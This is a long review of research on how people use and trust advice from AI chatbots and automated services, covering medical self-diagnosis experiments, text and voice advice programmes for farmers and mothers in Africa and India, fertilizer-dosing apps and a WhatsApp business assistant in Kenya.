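In an early study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell good medical answers from bad ones just by reading them. They took questions that patients had asked doctors on a health website and had GPT-3, now a very old model, answer them too. Four physicians graded the AI's answers as high or low accuracy. About 300 people then took part in three experiments. Each person read ten questions, each with an answer from a doctor or the AI.

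In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. In the second, they did not know the source, and they judged 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. Their willingness to follow the advice, on a five-point scale, averaged 4.00 for accurate AI answers, 3.85 for inaccurate ones and 3.68 for doctors' answers. These differences in willingness were small enough to be due to chance.

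These results are weaker evidence of overtrust than the paper's title suggests. Participants only imagined being the patient, and they rated answers without acting on them. An answer could be labeled "low accuracy" because most of the physicians had marked it "maybe", and such an answer is not necessarily dangerous. The grading may also have been too harsh. Physicians who knew which answers came from the AI rated them below the doctors' answers, but another group who did not know the source rated the two with no significant difference. The experiment still shows that readable, confident text can satisfy a layperson even when physicians have doubts about it.

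### How good medical advice gets lost

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what people decide after talking to a model. They gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios from a set of ten, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Three groups each used one model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

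| | Models alone, given the whole scenario | People using a model | People using a model, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named a relevant condition** | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | Worse |
| **Chose the right course of action** | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | No clear difference |

According to the paper's abstract, people with a model did no better than the control group on either measure, but they did significantly worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with a model named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

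The gap in the second row is smaller because the models often chose the wrong course too. People chose the right one about 43% of the time, and following a model that had the full facts would have raised that by only 13 percentage points on average. Most of the loss came from failing to identify what was wrong.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user added more symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and advised the other to lie down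 in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how the headache began, but a layperson has no reason to think it matters so much.

The models also made mistakes of their own, and one gave a user in Britain the Australian emergency number to call. As a result, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model.

An even larger loss came after the model had given the right answer. In each group, the share of people who named a relevant condition was more than 30 percentage points below the share of conversations that mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they would have done almost as well by picking from the model's suggestions at random. Many users left out a correct condition that the model had suggested, so this was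 underuse of the advice as much as overtrust.

A few users handled the models well. One held back a symptom and later used it to test the model's suggestions, and another redirected the conversation after the model misread the symptoms. Such skill cannot have been common, given the results. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, so a test with simulated patients would have missed much of the problem.

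The participants were reading about someone else's illness. A person with real gallstones knows where it hurts and might describe the symptoms better, though fear or pain could make her describe them worse. The age of the models is a bigger limitation, because the experiment ran from August to October 2024 and models have improved greatly since then. However, GPT-5.5 and two other models still underestimated the urgency of some cases in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test without human users.

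Trials of newer systems with real users have addressed different questions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested whether two specially designed AI agents prepared US patients for a doctor's appointment better than a plain chatbot. All three groups used AI, so the study cannot show whether patients were better off with it than without it. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) compared people who saw only ordinary search results with people who also saw answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its participants judged medical questions with settled answers and did not have to describe any symptoms.

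By asking questions, better models could obtain much of the information that users leave out. It is less clear that they would help users recognise the right answer. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that people may check an assistant's conclusions less right after answering its questions.

### Physicians with the same kind of help

The 46 dermatology physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues gained much more from AI than the people in the UK experiment. After they saw the system's answers, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 of them improving and one doing worse, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The study had no group that reconsidered each question without the AI, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the questions a second time.

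The physicians had medical training, but they also had an easier task. The system received every question in full and gave a single answer from a list of options, so the physicians did not have to work out which symptoms to mention or pick an answer out of a conversation. The two experiments therefore cannot show how much of the difference was due to expertise.

The fifth question in the experiments by Jones and colleagues allows a rough comparison, because the adviser always disagreed and, in two of the experiments with feedback, was right about half the time. The table gives each group's repair rate (the share of errors corrected) and resistance rate (the share of right answers kept). A ratio of 1 is no better than chance.

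| Who decided | Adviser | Repair rate | Resistance rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Students, unsure of their answers** | AI | 76% | 18% | 0.9 |
| **Adults, confident in their answers** | AI | 78% | 37% | 1.2 |
| **Adults, confident in their answers** | Another participant | 65% | 67% | 2.0 |
| **Physicians** | AI with sources | 64% | 65% | 1.8 |

The students could not tell right advice from wrong at all. Confident adults did somewhat better with the AI, and with human advisers they did about as well as the physicians. The human advisers persuaded less often, and mainly when they were right. This difference between human and AI advisers could still be chance, and the tasks were too different to compare the adults precisely with the physicians. But false claims tend to be hard to defend, which gives nonexperts one of their few clues, and an adviser who argues well for any answer removes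 it.

Physicians accepted advice more readily when they judged that a source supported it, whether the advice was right or wrong. In 23 cases, a physician who was right at first thought that a source supported the system's wrong answer, and in 15 of them the physician switched to that answer. They must have misjudged what they read, since no source can truly support a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even when it contains none.

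There were few such cases. The study also hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, and a famous name might have made the physicians even more trusting.

### Aversion and appreciation

Psychologists' findings on trust in algorithms seem to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", in which people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In 2019, Logg and colleagues described "algorithm appreciation", in which people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.

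The newer experiments suggest that both can be true, depending on whether people have seen the algorithm fail. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people relied heavily on the AI from the first conversation, before it had a track record. By the fifth conversation, they followed it 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. They followed human advisers 51% and 45% of the time, a difference that could be chance. Visible mistakes therefore reduced reliance on the AI far more than reliance on a person, as algorithm aversion would predict. But people still followed the unreliable AI more often than they should have, because advice that is right half the time on a two-option question contains no information. None of the four experiments tested an adviser that is usually right and occasionally wrong, which is where aversion would do the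 most harm.

The alternative to the algorithm also matters. The AI did better than other participants in that experiment, but many people would rather hear from a doctor. When Shekar and colleagues told some readers that a doctor had written all the answers and others that an AI had, the first group trusted the accurate AI answers more, though the label made little difference to most other ratings. People's confidence in their own judgement could also explain some of the conflict. In all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who were surer of their first answer were harder to persuade, so studies of people who think they know the subject will tend to find more aversion.

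If this explanation is right, advice that nobody can check should attract too much trust, because its mistakes stay hidden, while advice that users can check afterwards may attract too little. A farmer might stop using a rain forecast service that is usually right after seeing one forecast fail, but keep applying a recommended fertilizer dose that has been wrong for years.

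## Field trials of farm and health messages: how many people follow them

In the laboratory, a chatbot that argued its case could often change someone's answer within five minutes. But farmers and mothers who get a message worded the same for everyone, or for a large group, mostly carry on as before. In the largest set of trials, texts led about two farmers in a hundred to follow advice they would not otherwise have followed.

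### Six text programmes in Kenya and Rwanda

Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change*, tested six text programmes that ran between 2015 and 2019 and together covered 128,000 maize growers. A Kenyan public research agency ran one, two nonprofits, Innovations for Poverty Action and Precision Development (PxD), ran two, and One Acre Fund, a social enterprise that sells farm inputs on credit, ran three. All six promoted agricultural lime, which reduces soil acidity. Four also recommended particular fertilizers, mostly ones that few local farmers had tried. Farmers got between one and 28 texts a season, and a randomly chosen control group got none.

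People who have received advice may tell a surveyor they followed it even if they didn't, so the researchers counted purchases. One Acre Fund had records of its customers' orders. In the other three programmes, every farmer, texted or not, received discount coupons for lime and fertilizer, and local shops recorded who redeemed them.

Four of the programmes also surveyed farmers. In these, the odds ratio for lime was about 19% higher when based on farmers' reports than when based on purchase records. Some farmers may have bought their lime elsewhere. But in one programme, 17% of those who reported using lime without redeeming a coupon named a shop that had not stocked any, compared with 9% of other farmers who reported buying lime from a shop.

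Fabregas and colleagues combined the six results in a meta-analysis, an average that gives more weight to more precise trials. The texts multiplied the odds of following the recommendations by 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.29. If 10% of farmers would have followed the advice anyway, this would raise the share to about 12%. The average effect measured directly was also 2 percentage points.

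| What farmers did | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the lime advice | 1.19 | 1.11–1.27 |
| Followed the fertilizer advice | 1.27 | 1.15–1.40 |
| Used or bought inputs the texts did not mention | 1.00 | 0.93–1.08 |
| Followed the lime advice a season later, without new texts | 1.06 | 0.95–1.18 |
| Followed the fertilizer advice a season later, without new texts | 1.08 | 0.99–1.19 |
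| Followed the lime advice a season later, with new texts | 1.29 | 1.15–1.45 |

The effect seems to have faded once the texts stopped, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a lasting effect. New texts in the second season sustained it. Farmers did not buy less of other inputs to pay for the recommended ones, but some switched from one fertilizer to another. The advice may also have spread to farmers who got no texts. In Rwanda, One Acre Fund's customers belong to small groups, and the odds of buying lime were 14% higher for untexted farmers whose fellow members got texts than for farmers in groups with no texts. That is a difference of only 0.4 percentage points, and other ways of measuring the spread gave inconsistent results.

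With 773 farmers, the public agency's trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of 2 percentage points. About 12% of its control group bought lime, and reliably detecting a rise from 12% to 14% takes about 4,400 farmers in each group. The trial's odds ratio for lime was 0.87, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 1.42, which does not rule out a benefit from the texts. Fabregas and colleagues could not reject the possibility that all six programmes had the same effect on the odds, so the mixed findings of earlier, smaller trials may be largely due to chance, although six trials are too few to show that the programmes were equally effective.

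Such a small effect can still be worth paying for. Three texts at one cent each cost $0.03 per farmer, or $1.50 for each additional farmer who tries lime, compared with $38 to $46 for field days in western Kenya, where farmers saw test plots and talked to experts. For a very large programme of lime and fertilizer texts, Fabregas and colleagues estimate benefits of up to 46 times the cost of sending them. They did not measure harvests, so the estimate assumes that the farmers who responded gained about as much as agronomists' trial plots did.

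### What made the texts more effective

Repeating a message made farmers slightly more likely to follow it. One Acre Fund randomly varied how many times farmers got the same text, up to five times in Kenya and four in Rwanda. Each extra text raised the odds of buying lime by 3% in Kenya and 5% in Rwanda. The gain came from the second text, and further texts made no clear difference.

In two of the Kenyan programmes, adding detail to the texts did not clearly increase purchases of lime. Some farmers got a general text about lime, while others also got details of how acid the soil in their area was and how much lime to use. In one of the two programmes, the detailed texts taught farmers more about lime than the general ones did.

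One Acre Fund also tried wordings based on behavioural economics. Some texts compared farmers with other farmers, some urged them to order immediately, and some emphasised avoiding a loss instead of making a gain. None consistently worked better than a plain message. Addressing "your family" instead of "you" made the lime texts less effective.

One programme texted advice to farmers and also had a field officer phone some of them to go over it, so that they could ask questions. The calls made more farmers aware of lime but had no clear effect on how many bought it. Other farmers could request a call by texting back, but only 13% did. One Acre Fund offered a free hotline, which fewer than 1% used.

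### From purchases to harvests

Farmers made far more use of Avaaj Otalo, a voice service for cotton growers in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Cole and Fernando (2020) studied in *'Mobile'ising Agricultural Advice*. It sent a recorded message each week about weather, pests and crops. Farmers could also call a hotline and record a question, and an agronomist would record an answer. Only the weekly messages count as automated advice here, since a person judged each question. Of the 1,200 households in the trial, two-thirds got the service for two years, and half of those also got one in-person session a year.

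Nearly 90% of the farmers with access called the hotline, and 40% asked a question. On average, they used the service for about seven hours, including the weekly messages. Their trust in farm information received by phone had averaged 0.6 on a ten-point scale and rose by 5.9 points compared with the control group. The share who reported using such information in their decisions rose by 66 percentage points.

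The farmers' practices changed much less. A combined measure of recommended cotton practices rose by about an eighth of a standard deviation, which could be chance because the trial tested so many outcomes. Among the clearer changes, use of a recommended cotton seed and use of a recommended pesticide each rose by about 6 percentage points. The yearly in-person session rarely affected the results.

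It is unclear whether the farmers gained. They spent about 8% more on inputs, but their cotton yields rose by only 3 kg an acre from a base of 695 kg. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 25 kg to a gain of about 31 kg. That range includes no gain at all and, just barely, the 4% average yield gain estimated in the 2019 review by Fabregas and colleagues.

That estimate is weak evidence about text messages. It combines eight results, and four come from programmes with an in-person component, such as videos that staff showed to farmers in Uganda. Two more come from the two seasons of the Gujarat trial. Only the other two, from the Kenyan sugar cane trials, concern texts, and they conflicted.

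A later and much larger trial suggests a smaller gain. PxD's *Customized Digital Advice Can Help Farmers Reduce Crop Loss* (2025) describes a trial of Ama Krushi, a free voice service run by PxD and the government of Odisha, India. The trial began with 13,675 rice growers, and the main results come from surveys of 5,204 of them over two seasons. Farmers with the service reported 1.7% higher yields and 4.1% higher total harvests, and were 10% less likely to lose more than half their crop. The gains were especially large in areas hit by short, heavy rains, where the service could tell farmers to drain their fields. The service did not help against a severe river flood.

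If yields have a standard deviation of 30%, as in the earlier examples, it would take about 4,900 plots in each group to detect a 1.7% gain reliably. The Odisha result is therefore close to the limit of what such a trial can measure, and PxD treats the estimated rise in profits as only suggestive. PxD was also evaluating its own service. Cole co-founded PxD and Kremer sits on its board, so much of the favourable evidence on phone advice comes from people with ties to one provider. They did publish weak and null results, and the purchase records in Kenya and Rwanda do not depend on survey answers.

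*Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers* (Fafchamps and Minten, 2012) reports a well-known trial of Reuters Market Light, a commercial service that texted crop prices, weather and farming advice. A subscription cost about $1.50 a month in 2009, according to J-PAL's *Improving Price Negotiations and Profits through SMS-based Agricultural Information for Farmers*. The trial covered 100 villages in Maharashtra and found almost no effect. Farmers with the service linked its information to a number of their decisions, and where they sold their crops and how they graded them changed slightly. But on average they did not get significantly better prices. Farmers can check a price at the market before they sell, so distrust of the messages probably doesn't fully explain the result.

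### With or without an agent

If distrust of a faceless service is the main reason farmers don't follow advice, they should follow it more often when it comes from a person. Mishra, Roopa and Bhatt (2026), in *Phygital extension drives climate-resilient smallholder transitions*, tested this with 1,760 households in 160 villages in Uttar Pradesh, India. Farmers in one group of villages themselves used an app with advice on protecting soil and water. In a second group, trained agents presented the app's content and gave demonstrations. A third group had both the app and the agents, and a fourth had neither.

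After two years, farmers who used the app themselves, with or without an agent, reported adopting more new practices than those who relied on an agent alone. Compared with the control group, the share who dug drainage ditches rose by 40 to 49 percentage points in the two app groups, and the share who rotated crops rose by 6 to 9 points. Practices that most farmers already followed, such as spreading manure, hardly changed.

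A gain of 40 points is about twenty times the effect of the texts in Kenya and Rwanda, and it's hard to believe. Farmers reported their own adoption, and after two years of hearing about ditches they knew which answer was welcome. Only 45% of households in the app-only group owned a smartphone at the start, so unless many others bought one later or learned from neighbours, nearly every household with a phone would have had to start digging ditches to produce that gain. Mishra and colleagues also observed that many homes had a single smartphone, often held by a schoolchild, that older farmers could not use the app, and that women had to ask a male relative.

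The comparison between the groups may be more reliable than the size of the gains, if farmers in all of them exaggerated about equally. It is still unclear why agents alone did worse. Mishra and colleagues suggest that agents could not overcome obstacles within the household, but farmers who used the app on their own faced the same obstacles.

### Recorded calls to mothers

Kilkari, one of the world's largest phone services for health messages, sends Indian families up to 72 weekly recorded calls, from the second trimester of pregnancy until the child is one. *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program* reports a trial with 5,095 pregnant women in the state of Madhya Pradesh, about half of whom got the calls. Of the women who got the calls, 65% listened to at least half the content of those they answered.

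The calls had no clear effect on whether mothers fed their babies only breast milk, the trial's primary outcome. The relative risk (one group's percentage divided by the other's) was 1.04, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.23, so a modest benefit or a modest harm is still possible.

Modern reversible contraception was 3.7 percentage points more common among families who got the calls than among those who did not (relative risk 1.12). These figures imply rates of about 35% and 31%. Sterilisation of either partner since the birth was 2 percentage points less common among families who got the calls, which suggests that some chose a reversible method instead.

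The calls may have affected contraception more than infant feeding because they covered it more. According to *Cost-effectiveness of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication programme*, family planning took up 18% of the content and infant feeding took up 12%, including solid food and anaemia as well as breastfeeding. Families also had other sources of advice on both subjects. Kilkari's makers meant it to supplement the work of local health workers, and Scott, Ummer and colleagues (2021) called their companion study of the trial *Another voice in the crowd*. A mother who has already heard that she should give only breast milk learns little from a recording that repeats it.

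### Reminders and new claims

A message can work as a reminder or as a new claim. A woman who already believes in iron tablets can follow a text telling her to take today's without trusting the sender any further. But a farmer told to use lime for the first time has to accept that her soil is acid, that lime will correct it and that the extra maize will pay for it. When a reminder works, that is only weak evidence that people would believe the same sender about something new.

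The advice to use lime was nearly new to farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. In the programmes with survey data, only 32% of farmers who received no texts could name lime as a remedy for acid soil. The texts raised that share by 8 percentage points, which means far more farmers learned what lime was for than went on to buy it.

But in several ways the texts worked like reminders. They had about the same effect whether or not farmers already knew about the recommended inputs, and the advice on fertilizer, a familiar product, was at least as effective as the advice on lime. The effect faded after a season and returned when farmers got new texts. Fabregas and colleagues point out that in the simplest models of learning, repeating a message should make no difference, because the listener already has the information. They suggest that the texts worked partly by reminding farmers of the decision at the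 right time.

Another possible explanation for the fading is that some farmers tried lime, saw no benefit and gave it up. The response to the second season's messages cannot show what those farmers thought, because the texts had led only about two in a hundred to try lime, and the response came mostly from the others.

### Why most people do not follow

When 98 farmers in 100 carry on as before, a few of them were already following the advice. The others may not have noticed the message, may not be able to afford what it recommends, may distrust it, or may have judged correctly that it does not suit them. A better service might solve only the first three problems, and each needs a different solution.

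Inattention is the easiest explanation to test, because researchers can vary the number of messages. The gain from a second text shows that some farmers had missed or forgotten the first. In surveys after four of the programmes, 54% to 92% of texted farmers recalled getting any farm advice by text. In Odisha, farmers received 45 to 50 calls a season and listened to most of the content in only about ten. But a third and fourth text had no clear further effect, so inattention probably isn't the main reason farmers don't follow the advice, unless those who don't follow it never read such texts.

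Researchers can test whether money is the obstacle by removing the price. In one Kenyan programme, farmers got a coupon for either 10 kg of lime or a bar of soap, so choosing lime cost them no cash, though they still had to carry it home. The odds ratio for the texts was 1.15 (interval 0.86 to 1.54), which is too imprecise to show whether farmers were more responsive when lime was free.

In another experiment, One Acre Fund paid its field officers in western Kenya $0.50 for each farmer who adopted lime, and the share of farmers who bought it rose by 13 percentage points. Evidently, many farmers could afford lime but would not buy it unless someone pressed them. This does not prove that they were right to buy it, because the officers earned money from the sale whether or not the soil needed lime.

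The labour a practice requires can keep farmers from following advice as much as money can. In Uttar Pradesh, awareness of green manuring (growing a crop to plough it into the soil) rose, but its use did not. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the time and work it takes.

Farmers interviewed for *Designing with farmers*, a study in Zambia, named distrust of phone advice and low literacy as barriers. Spam is common in many poor countries, and Fabregas and colleagues note in their 2019 review that some farmers ignore any message from an unknown sender. Farmers do not always trust human advisers either. The same review reports that 70% of Indian farmers distrust what extension workers recommend.

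The trials suggest that distrust only partly explains why people don't follow the messages. In Gujarat, trust rose greatly but farming practices barely changed. In Kenya, neither a call from a field officer nor telling farmers that the advice came from local soil data increased purchases. A direct test of the role of distrust would send the same advice under different names, or give some farmers independent evidence that the source is reliable. The experiment in Tanzania gave farmers similar evidence about a product by publishing test results for local fertilizer, and they then bought more of it.

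Farmers may be right to ignore the advice, though this explanation is the hardest to test. The lime texts relied on soil data for whole areas, and plots within an area differ. Fabregas and colleagues looked at more than 9,000 soil tests from the study regions. Where the programmes recommended lime, 90% of the samples had a pH below 6.0, but only 68% were below 5.5, the usual limit for growing maize. By that standard, nearly a third of the plots may not have needed lime. However, in One Acre Fund's trial plots, lime raised yields about as much on soils above the limit as below it, which casts some doubt on the standard.

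The gain was also small. Fabregas and colleagues estimate the profit from 10 kg of lime at about $2.10, so a farmer with more urgent things to do could reasonably ignore the text. That would count as underuse because lime would have helped her, but it would hardly be a serious mistake.

Researchers could separate sound refusals from mistaken ones by testing every farmer's soil, sending everyone the same text, and comparing uptake on plots that needed lime with uptake on plots that didn't. At $15 to $20 each, the soil tests would cost far more than the texts. None of these trials did this, so they can't show whether farmers followed the advice more often when it was right for them. Farmers might have fewer sound reasons to refuse advice that was worked out for their own plot or by a chatbot.

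### Why the trials show so little about overtrust

Researchers cannot ethically send thousands of families advice they believe is wrong. In nearly all of these trials, the senders thought their advice was correct, or at least worth trying on a small patch. The results are therefore good evidence of how many people fail to act on advice that would probably help them, but they provide almost no evidence of how many would follow harmful advice.

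A few results bear on overtrust indirectly. Farmers who got a general text about lime bought it about as often as those whose text used soil data from their area, which was more likely to suit their land. If farmers had been weighing how reliable the advice was, the local data should have made some difference. The Gujarat trial comes closest to showing harm. Farmers there spent more on inputs, as the service had encouraged, without a clear gain in yield or profit. The estimates are so imprecise, though, that the extra spending may well have paid off.

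Low uptake also limits the damage a mistake can do, but many people may still act on the mistake if the audience is large. If a ministry sent a million farmers a wrong text that was as persuasive as the lime texts, about 20,000 of them would act on it.

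## Field trials of tailored advice, from fertilizer doses to AI chatbots

Adding soil data for the area did not clearly make text messages about agricultural lime more effective in Kenya, but those messages were still not tailored to individual plots. In some trials, advice tailored to a farmer's own field has raised yields and profits. Even then, users change the advice, follow half of it or choose the wrong part to follow.

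### A dose for each rice field

RiceAdvice is an Android app from the Africa Rice Center (AfricaRice), a research organisation. According to AfricaRice's policy brief *RiceAdvice*, a farmer answers about 20 questions on topics such as her location, water supply, rice variety, usual yield and the price of fertilizer. The app then recommends which fertilizers to use, how much of each and when.

Some of the adapting happens before the app gives any advice, when the farmer and an extension worker agree on a target yield, typically about a tonne per hectare more than she usually gets. Under a later instruction sheet, AfricaRice's *RiceAdvice* (2022), they base the target on her budget or on the harvest she wants. A farmer with little cash can therefore get a plan she can afford, instead of an ideal one she would have to cut by guesswork.

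Arouna, Michler and colleagues (2021), in *One Size Fits All?*, tested the app with 700 households in Kano state, Nigeria, randomly assigning their 35 villages to three groups. Extension agents visited every farm two to four times a season, so the groups differed in the advice they got, not in whether they were visited. In one group of 17 villages, the agents passed on the government's standard fertilizer recommendation. The table compares the other two groups with this one.

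| What farmers received | Villages | Yield per hectare | Profit per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice from the app** | 13 | 7% higher (250 kg) | 10% higher ($120) |
| **Advice from the app and free fertilizer** | 5 | 20% higher (730 kg) | 23% higher ($275) |

The profit figures count the free fertilizer as a cost, so the 23% is not simply the value of a gift.

Farmers in all three groups used about the same amount of fertilizer on average. Those with the app typically raised or lowered their doses as it recommended, changed the balance between two kinds of fertilizer and applied one of them earlier. The increases and decreases cancelled out, so an evaluation of average fertilizer use alone would have found no effect from the advice.

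The researchers recorded whether farmers followed the recommendations, but the policy brief does not report the rate. Farmers who also got free fertilizer harvested 480 kg per hectare more than those who got only the advice, though both groups used about the same total amount of fertilizer. Having the right products at the right time may have let them follow the plan more closely. If so, a shortage of cash or supplies reduced the other farmers' harvests by more than the advice raised them. But free fertilizer also left farmers with more money for labour or weeding, which could explain some of the difference, and five villages is a small sample.

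AfricaRice estimates that Kano would gain $59 million if all 124,000 of its rice farmers used the app. If they gained $120 per hectare on an average of 0.87 hectares each, the total would be about $13 million a season. The larger figure matches the profit from advice combined with free fertilizer, counted over two seasons, so it doesn't show what the app can achieve alone.

The average of 65 kg of nitrogen per hectare reported for farmers in Mali probably describes what they did without the app's advice. AICCRA, a programme of climate research for African agriculture, reports that average alongside the app's recommendations of 91 kg in one region and 114 kg in another. It also reports yields of 3.1 tonnes with farmers' usual practices and 4.5 tonnes with the app, and harvests of 48 and 50 kg of rice per kilogram of nitrogen, respectively. Dividing the yields by those harvests gives about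 65 kg of nitrogen for the usual practices, matching the reported average, and 90 kg with the app.

The same arithmetic suggests that the 45% yield increase in Mali came with nearly 40% more nitrogen. In Kano, the farmers gained without using more fertilizer overall, which is better evidence that the tailoring itself helped.

Owusu, Arouna and Narrod (2023), in *Is personalized better*, found that the app's effects on productivity in Nigeria waned after the early years. They suggest that consistent access to the app and fertilizer could sustain the effects. Another Nigerian trial, described in VoxDev's *Customised information improves agricultural extension uptake in Nigeria*, combined tailored advice with information about how much returns vary, and its effects were also moderate.

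### A chart that farmers read themselves

Nearly all rice farmers in Bangladesh use urea, a nitrogen fertilizer, and the government pays about half the price. Many farmers apply it too early, when young plants can use little of it. Islam and Beg (2021), in *Rule-of-Thumb Instructions to Improve Fertilizer Management*, tested a leaf colour chart, a plastic strip with four shades from yellowish green to dark green. A farmer holds the chart against a rice leaf, and a pale leaf means the crop needs nitrogen.

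Farmers were to check the leaves 21 days after planting. If the leaves were pale, they were to spread 27 kg of urea per acre and check again after ten days. If the leaves were dark enough, they were to spread none and check again after five. They were to continue this way until flowering, so one plot could get two applications and another four.

About 2,000 farmers in 105 villages took part, and a randomly chosen half received the chart and training. The table shows how closely they followed the instructions.

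| | Farmers without the offer | Farmers offered a chart and training |
|---|---|---|
| **Said they used the chart** | 5.5% | 56% |
| **Waited 21 days before applying urea** | 12% | 16% |
| **Urea per application (27 kg per acre recommended)** | 51 kg | 50 kg |
| **Applied urea after flowering** | 1.3% | 0.4% |

More than half the farmers said they used the chart, but only 4% changed their start date because of the offer, and the average dose stayed at nearly twice the recommended level. These figures are noisy because farmers had to recall the dates and doses. Even so, someone who asked only whether farmers used the chart would have greatly overestimated how closely they followed its rules.

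Total urea use still fell by about 8%, with no sign of lower yields. The main estimate is a 7% yield gain, but part of this is because the farmers with charts started with slightly lower yields. After the harvest, their yields were only about 3% higher than those of the other farmers. Their profits did not clearly change.

Farmers had little to gain from following the instructions more strictly. The average farmer saved 5.2 kg of urea, worth about $1.17 a season at the subsidised price, while her rice crop was worth about $300. If she feared that using less urea would shrink her harvest by even half a percent, it made sense not to cut back. In group discussions, some farmers said they spread urea at planting as a precaution against losing yield. The trial suggests that this precaution did little to protect their yield, but a farmer could not have learned that by watching one plot.

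Other farmers may never have understood the rule. The organisers recorded almost full attendance at the training, but only 59% of the farmers said they had attended. Interviews revealed that relatives had often gone instead, and Islam and Beg suspect that some of these relatives failed to explain the chart when they got home.

### When changing the advice helps

The two trials suggest several reasons why users depart from advice, and only the first reason in this table makes the advice better for the user.

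| Why she departs from the advice | Example | How researchers could find out |
|---|---|---|
| **She knows something the system does not** | One corner of her field is sandy and dries out quickly | Add that fact to the system and see whether its advice moves towards her choice |
| **She lacks cash or supplies** | The shop has run out of the recommended fertilizer | Give her the fertilizer |
| **She fears a loss** | She adds urea early, just in case | Pay her to follow the rule, or insure her harvest |
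| **She has misunderstood** | A relative went to the training | Ask her to explain the rule |

AfricaRice says that RiceAdvice works for irrigated fields and for rainfed lowlands with a good water supply, but that drought-prone fields would need more data on rainfall and soil type, because the crop's response to nitrogen depends heavily on soil moisture. If someone used the app for a drought-prone field, a farmer who knew that her soil drained quickly would have good reason to change the dose. A farmer with an irrigated field who reduces her dose because "this land gets plenty of water" may be correcting for something she has already entered in the app.

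A particular danger of tailored advice is that users may adjust for a fact the advice already takes into account. Suppose a farmer tells the app that she has little money, and the app halves the dose. If she doesn't know this, she may halve it again and apply a quarter of the original dose. As in Aitken and colleagues' theory about forecasts, she can combine the advice with her own knowledge only if she knows what the advice already includes.

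Comparing the harvests of farmers who followed the advice with those of farmers who changed it would not show which choice was better, because farmers who can afford the full dose may also have better land, and those who make careful changes may be more skilled. The free fertilizer in Kano is more informative because the researchers removed the obstacle of cost for farmers chosen at random. Precision Development's *Assessing the impact of leaf colour charts among cotton farmers* describes a newer trial that does something similar with motivation. It involves 1,253 farmers in Maharashtra and adds small financial incentives in three of its five groups. If the payments make many more farmers use the chart, misunderstanding cannot have been the main obstacle.

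### Business advice on WhatsApp

A fertilizer app gives one plan for a field, while a chatbot often gives a list of ideas and leaves the user to choose. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested what small business owners in Kenya do with such lists. They recruited 640 owners, with a median age of 26, through Facebook advertisements. The owners ran food stalls, clothing shops, poultry farms, internet cafés and other businesses.

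Half of the business owners, chosen at random, got free use of a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. The researchers had instructed the model to give three to five cheap, practical suggestions at a time, and users could type a number to learn more about one. The other half got links to standard business guides, which almost nobody mentioned afterwards. Over about two months, owners with the assistant sent it an average of 17 messages and received about 24 suggestions.

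The researchers combined each owner's revenue and profit into one index. Before the trial, they planned to compare owners who started above the median with those who started below it.

| Owners | Effect of the assistant, in standard deviations | 95% interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | No clear change |
| **Strong performers** | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 15% higher |
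| **Weak performers** | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 8% lower |

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version accepted by *Management Science*, reports a loss of nearly 10% for weak performers. It says that strong performers "may have benefited by over 15%", and the caution is warranted because the interval in the working paper includes zero. The gap between the groups is also smaller in the published abstract, at just over 0.20 standard deviations instead of 0.27.

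In most other experiments, AI has helped weaker workers more. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) finds that AI often raises performance and narrows differences among similar workers, and cites the Kenyan trial as an exception. The Kenyan result may differ because of the kind of task. Someone writing an advertisement can use the chatbot's draft almost unchanged, but a shopkeeper who asks how to earn more must decide which suggestion suits her shop, then find the money and time to carry it out.

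### Similar suggestions, different choices

Strong and weak performers sent the assistant similar numbers of messages on similar topics and got similar numbers of suggestions. Otis and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict whether an owner was a strong or weak performer from her questions. It was right 49% of the time, about the same as chance. A second model, which used the assistant's answers, did no better.

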